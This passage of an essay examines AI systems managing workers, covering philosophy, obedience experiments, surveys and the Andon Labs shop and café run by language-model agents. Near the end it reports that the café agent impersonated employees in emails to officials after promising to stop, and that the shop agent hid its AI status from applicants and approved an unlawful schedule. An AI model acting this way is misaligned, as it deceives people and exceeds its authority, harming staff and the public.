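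But it also counts against the substitution view. If Jane's supervisor tells her to mop during her break, she can object that this is unfair, and he has to justify himself or admit that he can't. A language model can produce a justification or an apology, perhaps a better one than his, but it has no job to lose and Jane can't hold it accountable. If Darwall is right, replacing the supervisor with a model changes Jane's relationship with whatever gives her orders, even if the orders are identical.

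The obvious reply is that the program doesn't need any authority because the company has it. Employers have always issued orders through notices and timetables, and a driver who runs a red light answers to the state and not to the lamp. This works well when somebody chose the rule. It works less well for an AI manager that invents an instruction at nine in the morning, if the owner first hears of it at noon. The owner can approve the instruction afterwards, but nobody was making the demand when Jane obeyed it. (Whether the law would still hold the owner responsible is a separate matter.)

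The relationship Darwall describes is already weak in many large organisations, where staff follow rules from people they have never met. But those people exist, and a persistent employee can sometimes find one of them.

### Managers that workers can't predict

Workers may also lose some of their freedom without losing their agency. In *Freedom under algorithms* (2025), Donoghue argues that people choose freely only if they can reasonably foresee the consequences of their choices. He imagines someone who wants to eat well and orders the healthiest dish on the menu, but always gets a random one. She still makes choices, but they don't get her what she wants.

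Donoghue thinks software puts workers in a similar position for two reasons. One is that machine-learning systems are hard to predict, and often become harder as they improve. The other is that software is "asocial". A worker can read a human manager's mood, hear from colleagues how he treated someone else, and count on him to know what most people consider fair.

Donoghue interviewed a courier whom Amazon Flex, an app-based delivery service, had sent to central London on a first shift. Late in the evening, the courier returned a dozen or so parcels to the depot to avoid ringing people's doorbells at that hour. Amazon replied with an apparently automated email saying that it expected couriers to try to deliver every parcel. The courier asked for some slack as a beginner and got much the same answer. A human manager might have given that answer too, but Donoghue argues that the courier could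 have made a good guess beforehand about how a human manager would react.

Human managers can be arbitrary too, but Donoghue replies that workers learn to deal with a bad manager, for instance by asking for time off on one of his better days. He also doubts that software can solve the problem by explaining its decisions. Explanations usually come after the worker has lost her account, and the system may have changed by the time she could use what she learned.

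Donoghue's evidence doesn't separate the effect of the type of manager from the effect of the type of contract. Most of his examples of unpredictable treatment come from gig workers, whom the platforms class as independent contractors. His examples of managers whom workers can challenge come from courier employees with a union and access to employment tribunals. He mentions contractor status as part of the reason for sudden dismissals. A fair test would compare two groups with the same contract, one managed by software and the other by people.

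His argument about asocial software also fits older systems better than language models, which learn from human writing. A model could recognise that a first shift is difficult. The courier could also ask it in advance what would happen to someone who brought parcels back, though the answer would be useful only if the company honoured it.

Even unpredictable software can produce predictable results. Donoghue mentions AlphaGo, the Go program that baffled experts with its 37th move in one game of a five-game match against a champion in 2016. It still won four of the games. A driver might not mind being unable to predict her next ride if she could predict her weekly pay, although drivers complain that they can't predict that either. Some programs are also easier to predict than people. A program that always dismisses workers for a third late arrival leaves less doubt than a supervisor who sometimes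 lets it go.

Where Donoghue is right, his points undermine the substitution view but don't support the instrument view. He cites research showing that drivers accept passengers who seem dangerous because they fear losing their accounts, even though Uber's stated policy is not to penalise such refusals. Unlike an actuator, a driver who does this is weighing one risk against another, under pressure and with poor information.

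### Obedience to a person

The philosophical accounts show what workers are capable of, but people may not use these abilities when someone gives them an order. The best-known evidence comes from Stanley Milgram's psychology experiment at Yale, published in 1963. According to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), Milgram recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50, who thought they were there to assist. Each man sat at a panel with 30 switches running from 15 to 450 volts. An experimenter told him to give another man a stronger shock after each wrong answer.

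The other man was Milgram's accomplice, and the shocks weren't real. When a participant hesitated, the experimenter used a series of set phrases, including "The experiment requires that you continue." Of the 40 participants, 26 continued to 450 volts.

Milgram later explained this by the "agentic state", in which people see themselves as instruments for carrying out someone else's wishes and no longer feel responsible for what they do. The name is confusing because philosophers use "agent" for almost the opposite. Milgram's explanation is very close to the instrument view, but it describes how people feel. A man who thinks of himself as an instrument still has to understand the order and find the right switch, and he can stop, as 14 participants did.

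The experiment doesn't fit the agentic state very well. Many of the men who continued also argued with the experimenter, sweated and trembled, which would be odd if they had handed over their responsibility. In another version, where the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth of participants continued to the end, and some told him that they were raising the voltage when they weren't. This version is the most like taking orders through a headset, at least when the system giving them has no camera.

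Later researchers raised further doubts. In 2020, Gina Perry and colleagues reanalysed Milgram's own follow-up data and found that participants who believed the shocks were painful were more likely to stop. Some of those who continued may therefore have guessed that nobody was getting hurt. Jerry Burger repeated the experiment in 2009 but stopped it at 150 volts for ethical reasons, and 70% of his participants were ready to go further. The experimenter's last phrase, "You have no other choice, you must go on", was the most like a direct order, and nobody who heard it continued.

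The social psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher concluded that the participants who continued in Milgram's obedience experiments were helping with a scientific project they believed in. They call this engaged followership, and it implies that the participants were responding to reasons, though bad ones. If they are right, an AI manager would get people to do harmful things mainly by persuading them that the work was worthwhile, as a human manager would.

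### Obedience to a robot

In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier, Newman and colleagues at the University of Manitoba compared people's obedience to a robot and to a human experimenter, using a much less distressing version of Milgram's experiment. They asked participants to change file extensions from .jpg to .png for up to 80 minutes, supposedly to produce data for a machine-learning system, and told them three times that they could leave whenever they wanted (described by two of the researchers in *Can robots be managers, too?*, World Economic Forum, 2014).

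Anyone who tried to leave heard up to four requests to continue. The first was polite ("Please continue. We need more data.") and the last was one of Milgram's own phrases, "The experiment requires that you continue." Half of the participants had a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat as their experimenter, and the other half had a Nao, a 58-centimetre humanoid robot with a childlike voice.

Among participants directed by a human actor, 86% worked for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46% of those directed by a robot. Many people argued with the robot or offered it compromises, and some thought it might be broken but continued.

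The robot had less authority than the man, but this may not be because it was a machine. It was also small and had a child's voice, while the man wore a lab coat, and a human child might not have had any more authority than the robot. *Placing robots in positions of authority* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013), an earlier report on the work, therefore limited its finding to "our particular robot". The groups may also have been small, since the percentages would fit 12 people out of 14 and 6 out of 13.

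According to IEEE Spectrum's *Study suggests that you will obey your future robot boss*, a person in the next room controlled the robot and chose its replies. The participants believed that the robot was highly intelligent, so the experiment could test how they responded to an apparent AI, but not how an actual AI would have used its authority. A current language model could argue with participants without a human operator, and might be more persuasive than the robot was with its fairly limited replies.

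The researchers also suggested that people may attribute the robot's authority to a person. Participants knew that a university had put the robot in charge, so they may have continued for the researchers' sake. That would fit the reply to Darwall that the machine only passes on the authority of whoever installed it.

A later series of experiments partly supports this explanation. In *Please continue, we need more data*, Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016) again found that about half of participants continued a tedious task for a robot after saying that they wanted to stop. They found no effect from changing the robot's body or making it seem more or less autonomous, and suggested that its perceived authority might matter more. If so, an employer could get people to obey an AI simply by making clear that it is in charge.

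### Unethical orders from an AI

Renaming files harms only the person doing it, but a more recent series of four online experiments with 1,701 participants tested whether people would harm someone else on the orders of an AI supervisor. In the first three, each participant played a human resources officer at an imaginary company that needed to cut costs. They had to recommend a pay cut of up to $5,000 for Jamie Williams, a 28-year-old single parent who earned $38,500.

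The participant first proposed a figure. The supervisor, who was either a senior colleague called Alex or a program called CompNet, then ordered a cut of $4,151 on the grounds that single parents take more sick days. After that, the participant made a final recommendation. The researchers calculated how far each person had moved towards the order:

adherence = (final figure − first figure) / (ordered figure − first figure)

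A score of 0 means the person ignored the order, and 1 means they obeyed it fully. For example, someone who started at $1,000 and finished at $2,000 would have moved $1,000 out of a possible $3,151, for a score of 0.32.

In the first experiment, the average score was 0.31 for the human supervisor and 0.24 for the AI. For someone who started at $1,000, that would be a cut of about $1,980 on the human's orders and $1,760 on the AI's. The AI had somewhat less influence than the human, but Jamie would still have lost a lot of money.

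In the next two experiments, the researchers tested whether people obeyed CompNet less because they thought it had less of a mind, meaning less ability to plan and to feel. Making the AI sound more human and describing it as able to feel emotions made no difference. Both versions scored 0.27, compared with 0.37 for a human. But a human supervisor described as bad at planning and lacking in empathy scored 0.26, almost the same as the AI's 0.27, while one described as thoughtful scored 0.42.

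People discounted orders from the AI about as much as orders from a human they considered thoughtless. This moderately supports the substitution view, because at least some of the gap depends on qualities that human managers can also lack.

In the last experiment, participants believed they were setting a real person's bonus. The supervisor told them to recommend only 8 cents because the other person was a single parent, and they again followed the human more closely than the AI (0.40 versus 0.29). But the participants themselves earned little more than a dollar and had no job to lose, so people who depended on an AI for their next shift might obey it more.

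Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors*, found that people also follow an AI less closely when it recommends doing the right thing, so resisting its bad orders may not be a sign of a stronger conscience. Their explanation is that people worry less about what an AI will think of them. This would lead people to resist some bad orders and ignore some good advice, so a company that wants an honest workforce wouldn't necessarily benefit from using AI managers.

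People do seem more likely than machines to refuse when an instruction is openly dishonest. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports on a series of experiments in which people delegated tasks to AI systems. The systems were often more willing than humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. The language models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well out of date, so newer models might refuse more often. But the comparison shows what a company may lose if it replaces a directed worker with a machine that is equally good at following instructions. In terms of the model, the worker's values still affect what she does, including when the instruction leaves no room for them. (Whether such refusals could keep an AI under control is a larger problem.)

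### Speaking a chatbot's words

The closest thing to a human actuator in this research is a person who repeats a chatbot's words. Corti and Gillespie (2015), in *A truly human interface*, call such a person an echoborg. She hears the chatbot's replies through an earpiece and speaks them aloud as she hears them. Practised speakers can do this with a delay of only a few tenths of a second.

The idea goes back to Milgram, who in the late 1970s had people speak words he supplied by radio. He called them cyranoids, after Cyrano de Bergerac, who tells a handsome but inarticulate rival what to say to a woman. When 11- and 12-year-old children spoke Milgram's words, the teachers who interviewed them noticed nothing wrong.

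Corti and Gillespie replaced the hidden person with a chatbot in three experiments. In the first, participants knew they were talking to one chatbot and one human, and had to tell which was which. All 21 who read the replies on a screen got it right, as did 18 of the 20 who heard two women speak them. But participants rated the chatbot as more human when they heard its replies spoken, giving it an average of 4.05 out of 10, compared with 2.14 on the screen.

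In the second experiment, the researchers told 58 people that they would talk either to someone speaking a chatbot's words or to someone pretending to be a chatbot. The words always came from the chatbot. Of the 28 people who met the speaker in person, 22 thought she was pretending, compared with 11 of the 30 who read the replies on a screen.

In the third, participants thought they were meeting a stranger. Afterwards, 14 of the 21 who had used a screen said they felt they had talked to a machine, compared with only 3 of the 20 who had met the speaker face to face. However, 15 of those 20 suspected that she was acting or following a script, and the face-to-face group felt less comfortable than the screen group.

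The chatbots of 2015 were poor at conversation, and a researcher had to type in what the participants said, which caused pauses of several seconds. With a current language model, far fewer people would probably suspect that the speaker was acting.

These experiments measured how other people saw the speaker. They show that people assume a speaker chose her own words, even when she chose none of them. Customers would probably make the same mistake about Jane, and be angry with her, if she refused them a refund on instructions given through a headset. The experiments don't show whether the speaker had stopped acting as an agent. She had almost no discretion over her words, but she still controlled her gestures and could have taken out the earpiece.

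Telling customers that an AI supplies Jane's half of the conversation may not help her much. In a follow-up, Corti and Gillespie (2016) told some participants beforehand that the words came from a chatbot. These participants were less likely to try to clear up misunderstandings, and so were people who read the words on a screen. Customers who knew about the AI might blame Jane less for the refund, but they might also stop making the effort to understand her.

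## How workers respond to software managers and human managers

People obey a machine somewhat less readily than a person. That alone doesn't show which they would rather work for, but when asked, most choose the person. Korn Ferry's *Taking Orders... From AI?* describes a survey in which about three in four workers were willing to work alongside AI agents, but only 30% were comfortable with an AI managing them. Workday, which sells personnel software and AI agents, sponsored the survey, so it had little reason to exaggerate workers' discomfort with AI managers.

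In the same survey, trust in AI agents was 36% at firms that had just started using them and up to 95% at firms that had used them for a while. Korn Ferry, a consulting firm, takes this as a sign that people get used to the agents. That may be right, but firms whose staff hated the agents probably dropped them, which would leave only the satisfied firms in the second group.

Very few people other than the staff of a shop and a café have worked under an AI manager, so most survey respondents were imagining one. Experiments can provide better evidence because researchers can give similar people the same work under either a software manager or a human one.

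### Fair decisions

In September 2016, Min Kyung Lee asked 228 people on Mechanical Turk to read a short description of one of four decisions at work (*Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, 2018). For each decision, some participants read that a manager had made it and others read that an algorithm had. They rated how fair the decision was and how much they trusted the decision-maker, both on a scale from 1 to 7.

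| Decision | Fairness: manager | Fairness: algorithm | Trust: manager | Trust: algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which machine part a factory worker should check | 6.21 | 5.90 | 5.33 | 5.52 |
| Calling in a barista at a few hours' notice | 3.96 | 3.61 | 3.66 | 3.29 |
| Which job applicants to interview | 5.78 | 4.20 | 5.37 | 3.55 |
| How well a call-centre worker talks to customers | 6.11 | 3.39 | 5.00 | 2.48 |

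The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance, but those in the last two are far too large for that. People doubted that an algorithm could judge applicants and employees. They thought it would search résumés for keywords and misread a caller's tone of voice. This contradicted Min Kyung Lee's prediction that people would think an algorithm fairer at these tasks because it would be less biased.

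Those doubts were sensible in 2016. A current language model can read a whole personal statement, so people might rate it higher today. But some participants objected on principle, including one who thought it wrong to judge an applicant by mathematics at all.

The barista's case shows how much the decision itself matters. When a human manager made the decision, calling him in at short notice scored more than two points lower than assigning the machine part. When an algorithm called him in, the score was only another 0.35 points lower. The comparison between the two decisions is rough because the jobs and participants were different, but many participants said they objected to the short notice, whoever gave it.

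For work that is already under way, the best evidence comes from a 15-day experiment in an Alibaba warehouse, described in *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022). Half the workers got their lists of items to pick from a machine. The other half got theirs from a person who, according to Olin Blog, was secretly following the same algorithm. The workers thought the machine was fairer, and those who got their lists from it were 15.56% to 17.86% more efficient, as Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms* reports.

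Both groups got the algorithm's assignments, so better assignments can't explain the difference. In the UCLA Anderson Review, the researchers describe the result as an effect of framing. A worker with a hard list may suspect a human supervisor of saving the easy ones for his friends, but would find it hard to suspect a scanner of favoritism. However, 15 days is too short to tell whether the effect would last once the workers were used to the machine.

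Robohub's *CSAIL study finds that human subjects prefer when robots give the orders* (2014) reported a similar, older result from MIT, where letting robots control human tasks in manufacturing was more efficient and workers preferred it. The project leader, Matthew Gombolay, added the condition that it "helps people to work together more fluently". Like the Alibaba machine, these robots assigned tasks and didn't judge workers' ability. The results therefore fit those of Min Kyung Lee, whose participants accepted an algorithm that assigned work and rejected one that assessed people.

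### Being watched by a machine

Some people may prefer to be monitored by software rather than by a person because software won't think badly of them. Raveendhran and Fast (2021) tested this in five experiments with 3,499 participants. In the first, 117 students expected to take a standardised test while an app tracked their behaviour. They could choose an app run by an algorithm or one in which a human analyst studied the data. The researchers told them that both apps improved performance equally, and about 79% chose the algorithm.

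In the second experiment, 215 MBA students considered two job offers with the same pay and benefits. Both companies made employees wear badges that tracked their social interactions. The students rated their likelihood of accepting the job at 3.54 out of 7 if an algorithm analysed the data and 2.66 if a person did. They expected to feel freer and worry less about disapproval under the algorithm. But both scores were below the middle of the scale, and in a follow-up that included a company without badges, people preferred that company.

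Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, found the opposite. They had 157 students meet on Zoom in groups and think of themes for a theme park. Either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" monitored them. (The feed was a Zoom account the researchers had created.) After three minutes, the assistant or the feed told them they weren't coming up with enough ideas. The students then worked alone for five minutes on attractions for the park. Those who thought an AI was monitoring them performed worse and criticised the surveillance more.

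The human assistant had met the students at the start, which could have made them friendlier to her. Schlund and Zitek therefore repeated the experiment with 117 people who saw only a name on the screen in both conditions. They got the same results, and participants also felt less autonomy under the AI.

The purpose of the monitoring may explain some of this conflict. Wrong feedback does little harm if it is only for the employee's own use, because she can ignore it. In another of Schlund and Zitek's experiments, 814 people imagined working in a call centre and objected less to an algorithm meant to help them develop than to one that evaluated them. But when Raveendhran and Fast told some participants that the company would use the badge data for personnel decisions, those participants still slightly preferred the algorithm (2.91 compared with 2.59).

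Another difference is that Schlund and Zitek's students had just received criticism, while most of Raveendhran and Fast's participants were predicting how they would feel. People may mind an algorithm's opinion more than they expect to. Someone who thinks the criticism is mistaken may also assume a person would have understood her better.

### What the job looks like to others

An AI manager might make a job seem less important even if the work stays the same. In *Algorithmic management diminishes status* (2024), Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues asked 229 full-time employees how much status their jobs gave them. They rated it 5.14 out of 7 on average and expected this to fall to 4.67 if an AI replaced their boss. Later studies suggested that this is because people assume software can manage only simple work, and so conclude that anyone it manages must have a simple job. Participants thought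 this about colleagues as well as themselves.

The fifth study used an actual language model, OpenAI's GPT-3, as the manager. It took place before the release of ChatGPT, when few people knew what such models could do. Each of the 202 participants proposed a name for a new coffee shop in Los Angeles, received written comments on it, and tried again. The manager then scored the second name out of 50, and the participants understood that the best fifth would earn a $1 bonus.

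GPT-3 managed all the participants and wrote the comments they received, but the researchers told half of them that their manager was a person. To make this believable, they delayed each response by 20 seconds. People who thought they had worked for an algorithm rated their status in the company's eyes at 3.17, compared with 3.63 among those who thought they had worked for a person. They also felt that the company had treated them with less politeness, dignity and respect (4.95 compared with 5.49).

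They did come to trust the manager more. Before the task, trust was 3.99 for the algorithm and 4.52 for the supposed person. After it, the scores were 4.33 and 4.62, and the difference between those two could be due to chance. According to UVA Darden, where Raveendhran is a professor, both groups had a positive experience overall.

This study comes very close to the substitution view's "all else stays the same", since even the manager was the same, but it still found a loss of about half a point on a seven-point scale. The loss isn't large, and it doesn't seem to put people off completely. In another study, 51% of participants chose to see job advertisements with algorithmic managers and 49% chose ones with human managers.

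The loss could also shrink, because it depends on the belief that software can handle only simple work, and anyone who has used a recent model has reason to doubt that. But Jane's job really is simple, so a better opinion of AI might not help her much.

### Lower pay without more anger

Most of these experiments tested how people react to the idea of a machine. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) instead built working software managers and let them set people's pay. The researchers recruited 382 players of the video game Minecraft and gave them three ten-minute rounds to make an iron pickaxe. After each round, a manager rated the worker as beginner (earning nothing), intermediate (20 cents) or advanced (50 cents).

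Some workers had a skilled player as their manager, and others had a program that followed rules based on how quickly the workers progressed towards the pickaxe. The human managers paid an average of 29 cents a round and the program paid 18 cents, about 40% less. Yet the researchers found no evidence that the program's workers felt less fairly treated or less motivated.

The difference in pay came from the ratings. The human managers rated workers as advanced 46% of the time, while the program did so 1% of the time and rated 88% of performances as intermediate. Before the first round, 61% of workers had described themselves as intermediate and 31% as advanced. If pay had followed these self-ratings at the same rates, workers would have earned about 28 cents on average, almost exactly what the human managers paid.

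Dong and colleagues think that people take a poor rating less personally when it comes from a machine. When a human manager gave the rating, workers' sense of fairness depended heavily on whether it matched their opinion of themselves. This link was weaker when a program gave the rating, but strong again when a human manager gave it after seeing the program's recommendation.

Some of the result may have a simpler explanation. The program wasn't clearly more likely than the human managers to rate workers below the workers' own estimates, but it was much less likely to rate them above those estimates. Many workers therefore lost money because they didn't get a generous rating. They also couldn't talk to each other, so they had no way to find out that workers with human managers were earning more, whereas in an actual company someone would eventually compare payslips.

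A second program, which the researchers had trained on people's ratings of gameplay videos, paid only 11 cents a round. Its workers thought it less fair and lost motivation. It is hard to tell whether they were reacting to the size of the pay cut or to the way the program rated them.

*Fairness Vs. Sociability* (Choi and Chao, 2021), a conference poster, gives some support to the idea that people take bad news better from a machine. It found that people responded more positively to an unfavourable decision if it came from an AI, because they thought it fairer. They preferred favourable decisions to come from a person. Praise from a manager is partly social, and when it comes from a program, no person is expressing pleasure at the employee's work.

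### Drivers and warehouse workers

Ride-hailing drivers have probably worked under software managers longer than anyone else. Lindsey Cameron of the Wharton School studied them for seven years and found that many liked the work and thought it gave them choices. A driver might complete a dozen rides in a shift but interact with the app more than a hundred times. Drivers who generally went along with the app's nudges and drivers who manipulated the information it received both saw themselves as skilled.

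Cameron calls this a "good bad job". The frequent choices keep drivers engaged, but they can hide deeper problems with the work. Under the discretion formula, a hundred small decisions add up to many bits, even though none of them lets the driver set the fare.

Most of the concern in warehouses is about health. In 2023, researchers at the University of Illinois Chicago published a survey of 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers. Of these, 41% reported an injury at work, and 69% had taken unpaid time off in the previous month because of pain or exhaustion. In December 2024, US Senate committee staff reported that Amazon's warehouses had recorded over 30% more injuries in 2023 than the industry average. Amazon disputed the report.

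These figures don't show that software caused the injuries. Amazon also sells fast delivery, and a human foreman with the same targets could have pushed people just as hard. The Senate report has more useful evidence from the early months of the pandemic, when Amazon temporarily stopped disciplining workers who missed their speed targets. According to the report, an internal team concluded that this had reduced the risk of injury and asked the company to make the policy permanent, but Amazon refused. Amazon says the team's analysis was flawed. If the team was right, the discipline contributed to the risk of injury, and suspending it reduced that risk without any change of manager.

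### Is it the manager or the terms?

The main difficulty with evidence from real workplaces is that software managers usually arrive together with piece pay, closer surveillance or weaker contracts, so comparing the old job with the new one measures the effect of all these changes at once.

Let Y be some measure of how workers are doing. The manager is either human (h) or software (s), and the terms are either old (0) or new (1). The difference between the old job and the new one is then:

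Y(s,1) − Y(h,0) = [Y(h,1) − Y(h,0)] + [Y(s,1) − Y(h,1)]

The first bracket is the effect the new terms would have had if a human manager had introduced them. The second is the effect of replacing that manager with software. A study of real workplaces can usually measure only the left side of the equation, because it has no data on Y(h,1), the outcome under a human manager who imposes the same terms as the software.

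One of Raveendhran and Fast's experiments happens to include all three cases. They asked 1,063 people to imagine a job at a consulting firm. With no monitoring, 82.4% liked their situation. If employees wore tracking badges and someone in the firm's personnel department analysed the data, the figure was 41.4%. If an algorithm analysed it, it was 47.4%. In percentage points:

47.4 − 82.4 = (41.4 − 82.4) + (47.4 − 41.4)

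−35 = −41 + 6

Monitoring accounted for a fall of 41 points. The algorithm may have made the monitoring slightly less unpleasant, although the 6-point difference could be chance in groups of this size. A researcher who compared only the unmonitored job with the algorithm would see a fall of 35 points and wrongly blame the algorithm. These people were only imagining the job, but researchers could make the same mistake with real injuries or resignations.

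The Alibaba experiment and the coffee-shop study gave everyone the same instructions and changed only who appeared to be in charge. This isolates the effect of people's beliefs about managers, but it excludes any difference in how a human and a machine would actually behave, which might matter much more. The Minecraft experiment kept the pay scale fixed but allowed for such differences by letting each manager give its own ratings.

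In a field experiment at a company, Tong and colleagues (2021), in *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, separated the effect of the quality of an AI's feedback to employees from the effect of telling them where it came from. The AI's better feedback made employees more productive, but learning that it came from an AI made them less so. An employer could see this as a reason not to tell staff about the AI, but would then be getting the benefit by deceiving them.

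These studies don't cover the conditions that probably matter most, such as whether a worker has a contract and whether she can afford to quit. They are also too short to show physical harm such as a worn-out shoulder. The Minecraft workers spent about 40 minutes under their managers.

The distinction matters for deciding what to change. Bringing back a human supervisor won't prevent any injuries if the penalties cause them and the supervisor still enforces those penalties. The distinction may still seem academic to a picker whose employer introduced the software and the quota on the same day. The software may even be the reason for the quota, since timing every movement used to be too expensive.

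### No favourites and no temper

The Alibaba workers apparently worked faster because they thought their instructions were fair, and the students who thought an AI was monitoring them did worse than those who thought a person was, though the task was the same. These results count against the instrument view, since people's output depended on what they believed about the manager as well as on what it told them to do, which isn't true of an actuator. The warehouse injuries don't support the view either, because people may get hurt when an employer treats them as the machine parts they aren't.

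The substitution view is more accurate, but too broad. Telling people that their manager is an algorithm changes how fair the work seems and how respected they feel, even when nothing else is different. People often trust an algorithm more than a person to assign tasks, but they have usually trusted it less to judge them. These effects look small compared with those of short notice or constant monitoring, which a human manager can impose too.

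Some workers would gain a lot from a manager with no favourites and no temper. The narrator of *Manna* liked the program because it never yelled, and an employee whose supervisor bullies her or gives the good shifts to his friends might reasonably prefer a program too. But a manager with no favourites can still be unfair. The Minecraft program applied the same rules to everyone but rated almost nobody as advanced, so the workers whom a human manager would have paid the most lost out.

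Dong and colleagues worry about what happens when workers stop getting angry. A human manager who cuts pay by 40% has to face the workers he underpaid, and their anger is one of the few things that might make him reconsider. If workers blame nobody because a program set the rate, they will be calmer during their shifts, but their employer will have less reason to raise their pay.

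## A shop and a café managed by language models

The Minecraft players worked under their managers for about 40 minutes, but a handful of people in San Francisco and Stockholm have worked under language models for months. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by letting them run real businesses, opened a shop and a café in the two cities in April 2026. People serve the customers, and an AI agent manages nearly everything else.

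Andon Labs wants to build organisations that run without "humans in the loop", meaning people who check an AI's decisions, according to *Andon Labs*, a profile on the website of Y Combinator, which invested in the company. The profile calls the safety that such people provide "a mirage".

The company had already worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, in which an agent based on Anthropic's model Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the first version lost money, and the staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. A later version with a better model and better tools mostly stopped losing money, but Anthropic still found it naive about contracts and impostors.

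### The shop in San Francisco

The company signed a three-year lease for the shop, Andon Market, at $7,500 a month. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company credit card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). The company's launch post, quoted in Blooloop's *Andon Market*, said it let Luna "do whatever it wanted" with the space.

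Luna chose the brand, opening hours, prices and stock, which includes books, candles and games. It also commissioned a mural. It monitors the shop through security cameras, and customers can talk to it by picking up a corded phone. When Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) described the shop in April, the human attendants were greeting customers and restocking shelves.

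Luna runs on Claude, but Andon Labs has changed the version. The company says Luna was running on Claude Opus 4.8 when it decided to dismiss an employee, and News Anyway reports it was running on Claude Fable 5 during another incident in July. The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6, which may have been an earlier version.

Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, claims that the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and asks "the Board" for help when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy. A model's description of its own independence is weak evidence, and people steered the dismissal much more than the post suggests.

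Luna made some obvious mistakes. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the other 999 up for sale. The day after the opening, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask if someone could come in.

In June, John Torous and Jill Noorily, who work on digital psychiatry at a hospital, tried to buy two mugs. Luna was offline, and the employee in the shop wasn't authorised to accept cash or a card. Torous and Noorily spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna, which sent them payment links that failed and contradictory instructions. The mugs eventually arrived broken.

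### The café in Stockholm

The agent at Andon Café is called Mona and runs on Google's Gemini. Andon Labs gave Mona about $21,000 and told it to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details itself, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*.

Mona's first obstacle was BankID, the digital identity system that people in Sweden use to sign contracts and deal with the authorities. Mona couldn't use BankID, so it chose suppliers that didn't require it. A Croatian report, tportal's *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI*, says Mona signed a three-year electricity contract for this reason, without comparing prices. Mona had to ask people for help with the business registration and tax filings.

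While applying for an alcohol licence, Mona also emailed officials under the names of Andon Labs employees without asking them. It reasoned that officials would take a real person more seriously. When the company objected, Mona promised to stop, but it soon sent another email under a different colleague's name. The employees took no part in this, so the AI was exploiting their standing as people rather than their ability to observe or do physical work.

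In the kitchen, Mona depended on the baristas' judgement. It ordered 120 eggs for a café that has no stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf in view of customers and called it the "Hall of Shame" (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*).

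Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the repeated orders on the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. When an old order dropped out of that window, Mona had no record of buying the item. Bread was a daily problem. On some days Mona ordered too much, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reported that by early May the café had sold just over $5,700 worth of food and drink and had less than $5,000 of its budget left. Trade seems to have slowed a lot since then. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported in November that the café makes fewer than 10 sales on most days, and that on many days the fees for running the model equal or exceed the takings. If each customer spent $10, the café would take less than $100 on most days.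 That wouldn't pay a human manager's wages either, so the fees don't make Mona more expensive than a human manager.

### How the agents hired people

Luna advertised on the job site Indeed and held about 20 interviews by video call with its camera off. The calls lasted 5 to 15 minutes, and some applicants received an offer after a single call. Luna rejected computer science and physics students because they had no experience in shops. Mona turned down people with doctorates or engineering careers who had never worked in a café. It first invited candidates to meet it in person at the café, and later switched to phone interviews.

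Both agents used a sensible criterion that many human managers would also have used. But Luna sometimes didn't tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. When one applicant pointed out that the camera was off, Luna replied, "You're absolutely right. I'm an AI. I have no face!" It said that being an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing" because it might confuse people and put off good candidates.

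Luna kept quiet about being an AI, and a human manager has no equivalent fact to conceal. Luna expected that some people would refuse to work for an AI, and wanted them to apply anyway. The new employees would soon have found out, but by then they might have turned down other jobs.

Luna hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026). When it launched the shop, the company wrote that "for now" no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone.

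### Lenient managers

Both agents were extremely lenient. According to LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), which summarises the company's own post about its first four months as an AI employer, they approved every request for time off. Seven of these came with less than 48 hours' notice and left the business closed. The agents also forgave 27 late arrivals without giving a single warning. (The blog's author appears to be an AI agent, although most of what it says about Luna agrees with other reports.)

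The AI managers paid above the market rate and offered more when people asked. Luna once offered to send an employee money through the payment app Venmo, although it had no account. When another employee wanted to work every day in May to save for a car, Luna agreed, which LobsterBlog says broke California labour law. Luna later wrote, "I was optimizing for feeling like a good employer rather than being one." A human supervisor might also have agreed out of kindness, but would probably have noticed during the month that the employee never had a day off.

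In other ways, the agents were worse to work for. Mona operates around the clock and often messaged the baristas in the middle of the night, which a human manager would have had to lose sleep to do. According to PC Gamer, people in Sweden frown on contacting staff outside working hours. Mona could easily have saved its messages until morning, so the problem comes from how somebody set it up.

Luna also changed the staff handbook after seeing camera footage of an employee using a phone during a quiet hour, according to Success. The magazine also reports that Luna paid its female employees $2 an hour less than the man it hired. With so few employees, this isn't enough to show bias, and the man may have asked for more. But an employer who let the same model set wages in a thousand shops would need to find out whether it was biased.

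### The dismissal

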